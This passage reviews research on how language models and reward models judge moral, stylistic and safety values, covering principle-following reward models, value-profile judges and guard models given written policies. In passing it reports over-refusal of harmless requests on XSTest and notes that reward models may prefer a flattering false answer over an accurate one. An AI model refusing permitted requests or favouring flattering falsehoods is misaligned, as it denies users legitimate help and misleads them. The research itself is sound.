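A model could also reach moral verdicts by matching new cases to similar ones from its training, without using moral domains. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, argue that models do roughly this. They trained two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, on everyday situations with short verdicts. In one situation, someone reminds a coworker who crashed into their car to pay for the repair, and the verdict is "You should."

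For each new situation, the researchers took a random sample of training examples and gave each one a score:

score = similarity of internal activity to the new situation × probability of the example's own verdict.

They then compared the higher-scoring half of the sample with the other half. In at least 97% of new situations, the model also assigned a higher probability to the verdicts from the higher-scoring half.

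Two other explanations weaken this evidence for matching. A common verdict tends to be probable in any situation, so an example with that verdict scores higher and the new case is likely to receive the same verdict, even if the two situations have nothing in common. Similar situations also tend to deserve similar verdicts, so a model that understood the moral issue could pass the same test. Retraining the model without the most similar examples would show whether it depends on them.

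In the data, kicking a child out of his own birthday party and not telling one's mother about smoking weed both have the moral domain label "authority", though they look very different. Training Mistral-7B to name the domain before answering brought its answers closer to the reference answers. But in three of four comparisons, the ten highest-scoring training examples were no more likely than before to share the new situation's domain, so the improvement did not come from relying more on examples from the same domain.

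Liu and colleagues also trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to identify the moral domain of a situation. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 210,000 examples did not improve its accuracy on new situations in one dataset and improved it little in the other, but more data steadily improved its ability to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Such a model seems to learn pleasant and unpleasant wording much more easily than moral domains, although disagreement among the people who labeled the domains may also have limited its accuracy.

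### When a general sense of good and bad helps

A model may have some knowledge of a value that it was never trained to judge. Suppose its estimates of that value have a correlation of 0.6 with the truth, which is enough to pick the better of two answers about 70% of the time. Now suppose it gives equal weight to a general impression of how good each answer is. If this impression has a correlation of g with the value, and its errors are unrelated to those of the estimates, the combined score has a correlation with the truth of

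(0.6 + g) / √(2 + 1.2g).

The arcsine formula then gives the accuracy:

| Correlation of the general impression with the value (g) | Accuracy of the combined score |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 76% |
| 0 | 64% |
| −0.6 | 50% |

The general impression raises accuracy from 70% to 76% when good answers also tend to rate higher on the untrained value. It lowers accuracy to 64% when the two values are unrelated, as grammar and morality are in the 68 sentences. When the values conflict, it can cancel everything the model has learned about the value.

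Cho and colleagues' price results suggest that models rely most on the general impression when they have little specific knowledge, as is likely for a value without training data. Cho and colleagues tested only language models, but reward models built from these may do the same. This would often help in judging kindness or fairness, since an answer that seems good in general is usually kind and fair too. It would be less reliable for factual accuracy. If a user asks about a factory's safety record, a false answer describing a company that takes good care of its workers may seem better than an accurate one that lists deaths and injuries.

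## Reward models that are told in words which value to judge by

Developers can state a value in words to try to keep a judge from relying on a general impression of an answer, as Cho and colleagues did by defining economic value. Principle-following reward models similarly receive a written principle with each prompt and score the answers by it, so a new value requires a new sentence instead of the new labels that a separate numerical score would need. The method still depends on transfer, because the model has to apply principles it wasn't trained on. It works fairly well for principles about writing quality, but the evidence for moral and safety principles is more mixed.

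### One set of answers, two principles

A principle-following model receives a principle P, a prompt x and several answers y₁, …, yₖ, and computes

r(P, x, yᵢ) for each answer yᵢ.

Changing P can change the order of the same answers. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for the perfect strategy for stealing a PlayStation, and the principle favors gentle teasing and playful correction. The middle column shows the scores, from 1 to 5, from the paper's own model, which has the same name. The last column shows the order one would expect under a different principle, that answers should clearly discourage crime.

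| Answer | Score for gentle teasing | Expected rank for discouraging crime |
|---|---|---|
| Serious refusal with legal alternatives | 1 | 1st |
| Joking refusal with legal alternatives | 4 | 2nd |
| Joke about a cunning plan, then a mild warning | 5 | 3rd |
| Playful opening, then tools and steps | 2 | 4th |

RewardAnything also produces a ranking, which here placed the serious refusal above the answer with tools and steps, although the refusal had the lower score. Its written reasoning includes the objection that the steps encouraged theft, which the teasing principle doesn't mention. The model's standing instructions prohibit endorsing harmful content, so the ranking probably also reflects a value that isn't in the principle.

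### How RewardAnything learned to follow principles

An earlier project, SALMON, introduced "instructable" reward models in 2023. According to Yu and colleagues, its developers released the trained assistant but not the reward model, which they did not systematically test on new principles.

Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles in five groups: content, structure, tone, logic and style. One favors relevant examples, and another favors clear language without jargon. They used 150 principles for training and kept 50 for testing. For each combination of principle and prompt, several language models tried to write answers that followed the principle. Four strong models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then scored and ranked the answers. An algorithm looked for the longest ordering that enough of the four models (for example, three) agreed on, and used it as the core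 of the reference ranking.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 4,000 of these rankings with the reinforcement learning method GRPO. The model wrote 20 evaluations of each set of answers, and evaluations closer to the reference received more reward. Larger mistakes lowered the reward more, so if the reference scores were 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two answers would lower it more than swapping the last two.

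The test, RABench, combines the 50 unused principles with new prompts. Two people checked each reference ranking, and the researchers kept the 1,002 rankings that both accepted. The two agreed 89% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0.57 implies a chance agreement of about 74%, which would occur if each person accepted about 85% of the rankings. Both would then have accepted about 79%, so the check removed roughly a fifth of the cases, probably including many of the debatable ones. The people also saw the models' ranking before judging it, which makes agreement more likely than if they had ranked the answers themselves.

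### How much of the score comes from the principle

The table shows how often each judge put two answers in the same order as the reference.

| Judge | Accuracy on RABench |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% |
| FsfairX, an ordinary reward model | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on the same rankings without the principles | 67.4% |
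| GRM-Llama3.2-3B, an ordinary reward model | 64.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary reward model | 63.0% |

Training improved Qwen3-8B by more than 10 points on principles it had not seen, so what it learned carried over to new ones. But a judge that was not shown the principle still reached 67.4%, far above chance, so the principle accounts for about 14 of the 32 points by which RewardAnything beats guessing. By the arcsine formula, 67.4% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52 between general quality and adherence to the principle. That correlation is plausible because the answers came from models of very different ability, and weak models tend to write answers that are both worse overall and further from the principle.

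GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 are two of the four models that helped produce the reference rankings, so their high scores are unsurprising. RewardAnything learned from the consensus of the same four models, so its score partly measures how well it imitates them.

Replacing RewardAnything's training method with supervised fine-tuning on the same data reduced its accuracy to 62.3%, below the untrained model's. Yu and colleagues compare this fine-tuning to SALMON's method. Preventing RewardAnything from writing out its reasoning before scoring reduced accuracy to 73.9%.

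Better evidence that the model follows principles comes from a test that kept the answers fixed and changed only the principle. The hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark pairs short, correct answers with detailed, incorrect ones. RewardAnything chose the correct answer 82.5% of the time when the principle was to consider only correctness, and notably less often when the principle gave length and correctness equal weight. Yu and colleagues conclude that unclear priorities confuse the model, but the model may have been following the principle. A judge that gave length equal weight would sometimes prefer a long, wrong answer, which the benchmark counts as a mistake.

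*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested RewardAnything on human labels. Its PrincipleBench has 487 pairs of answers in which three annotators agreed that one answer satisfied a principle, such as avoiding repetition, and the other did not. The model had to choose the right answer in both possible orders, which made the test stricter than RABench. RewardAnything did so for 73.5% of the pairs. On another benchmark, its accuracy was 77.1% when the better answer came first and 65.1% when it came second, so its choices depend partly on the order.

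The NVIDIA researchers also trained their own judge, which avoids this problem by reading one answer at a time. It predicts whether the answer satisfies the principle, and its score is

log P(yes) − log P(no).

This judge was right on 91.6% of PrincipleBench. A Bradley–Terry model trained on similar data but given no principle was right on 89.5%. The difference is about ten pairs and could be due to chance. An answer that repeats itself or contains false information is usually worse overall, so a judge of overall quality can get most of these pairs right.

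### Training an assistant from one principle

Yu and colleagues also trained an assistant, Qwen3-8B, with RewardAnything as the only source of reward. Their principle was to refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones, and make refusals gentle and constructive. This principle, which was not among the 200 principles, is the closest the study comes to a moral one. They used 2,000 prompts and collected no new preference pairs. For comparison, they trained a second copy of Qwen3-8B with a Skywork reward model.

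On XSTest, the assistant trained with RewardAnything refused slightly fewer harmless requests than the original model or the second copy. It still refused most unsafe requests, and more of its refusals offered sympathy and alternatives. GPT-4.1 also preferred its general writing to that of the other two.

This is useful evidence that a written principle can replace new labels in training. It is weaker evidence of transfer to a new value, because Qwen3-8B, the base model for both the assistant and RewardAnything, had already learned to refuse harmful requests. GPT-4.1 also helped produce RewardAnything's training data, so the two models may favor similar responses.

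### Judges that write their own principles

A judge could also choose its own principles for each prompt. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek, 2025) tested whether this helps by comparing judgments made without principles, with principles the judge wrote itself, and with filtered principles. For the filtered set, GPT-4o wrote principles and scored the answers, and the researchers kept the principles that led to the correct verdict. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench's Chat Hard section.

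| Principles | GPT-4o | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 59.1% |
| Written by the judge | 75.9% | 64.0% |
| Filtered | 77.8% | 68.0% |

GPT-4o's score did not improve with its own principles. With the filtered ones, it rose from 75.9% to 77.8%, a difference of about nine of the 456 pairs. Both kinds raised Gemma's score on this test, but on a test of precise instruction following, only the filtered principles helped either model, by 1.2 to 1.5 points.

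The filter requires the correct answer, so it can't be used for a value without labels. It may also select principles that reveal the answer. For the request for a poem about autumn leaves, a principle that the poem must mention autumn would nearly determine the answer.

Liu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a 27-billion-parameter judge, DeepSeek-GRM, to write better principles. It earned a reward of 1 when its scores put the labeled best answer first and −1 when they didn't. This training favors whatever principles reproduce the existing labels, so it doesn't let a user choose a different value. As a compromise, *AdaPRA* (2026) gives a judge of data-science agents written criteria but lets the judge revise them.

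### Moral and cultural values

In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested judges on values that people disagree about, such as the importance of God, national pride and the acceptability of abortion. They based 18 value profiles on responses to the World Values Survey. GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers that took different sides, in several styles. A religious user and a secular user should prefer different answers from the same pair, so a judge can't do well by ignoring the profile and recognizing general quality.

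The best of six judges was right about 75% of the time when it received a user's full profile, which contained about 200 statements of values and four style preferences. With only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99%, partly because the researchers had kept only the conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under this condition. Still, the gap suggests that the judges had more trouble finding the relevant value in a long profile than applying it.

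Without a profile, the judges tended to prefer secular answers and those with less national pride or respect for authority. These preferences had little effect once the judges were given the user's values, since accuracy was only one or two points higher for secular users than for others. Style had a larger effect. When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched their preferred style, and the judges weren't told which mattered more, they chose style more often, by an average of about 33 points.

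Models' training data contains a great deal about religion and patriotism, so Ghate and colleagues mainly tested whether judges can switch between familiar values, which is easier than judging by a value that is new to them.

### Safety rules that change

Guard models judge whether conversations or images violate a safety policy. Some now receive the policy in writing, which lets researchers change a rule and see whether the verdict changes too. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took conversations that violated a policy and removed only the violated rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to follow written policies, answered "safe" in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general language model, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first.

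DynaGuard seems to have judged many conversations by an older idea of what is unsafe. Some verdicts may instead have come from a rule that remained in the policy and also covered the conduct. The comparison with Qwen3-4B is less certain because that model missed many violations even with the full policy. If the 64% includes those cases, it partly reflects the model's tendency to answer "safe".

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, trained a guard model for images to avoid this failure. Their training pairs show the same image under two policies, one that blocks it and one that allows it. Nudity might be acceptable in medical education but not on a family website, for example. If s_block and s_allow are the model's scores for the verdict "unsafe" under the two policies, the added penalty is

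max(0, m − (s_block − s_allow)),

where m is the smallest gap that avoids a penalty. An ordinary preference pair compares two answers by one standard, while this pair compares one image by two standards.

The 7-billion-parameter version was right 86.3% of the time on policies from the families used in training and 69.9% on policies held out of training. People and Gemini 3 Flash both did better on the held-out policies (90% compared with 88% for people, and 78.3% compared with 70.1% for Gemini), so those policies were not harder in general, and the drop mostly reflects their unfamiliarity. But the network that Song and colleagues started from scored only 50.7% on the held-out set, so much of what the trained version learned about following policies did carry over.

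The gains from such training can also be narrow. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding written policies to the training of a small guard model raised its score from 64.8 to 70.3 on a benchmark with policies from the same safety domain, but barely changed its scores on two other benchmarks.

In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave language models 1,000 conversations and asked which policy rules each conversation violated. Some policies used invented frameworks, with fictional concepts that no model could have learned in training. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score of the ten general models they tested. It identified exactly the right set of rules in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when rules had exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% when the policy used an invented framework.

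Finding the exact set is a demanding standard, and the average policy grew from 16 rules in the first test to 33 in the third. If false alarms were as common as missed violations, the published error rates imply that GPT-5.5 misjudged about 4% of individual rules in the first two tests and 7% to 8% in the third. A judge that never reported a violation would misjudge about 21% of the rules in the third test. GPT-5.5 therefore applied most of the unfamiliar rules correctly, but it made about twice as many mistakes per rule as it did on familiar ones.

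The rules in these policies describe particular conduct, such as recommending that someone publish a person's exact location. Whoever wrote such a rule had already decided what privacy requires in that situation. If a developer writes only "respect privacy", the judge has to infer this from what it learned about privacy earlier, which limits how well the principle can work.
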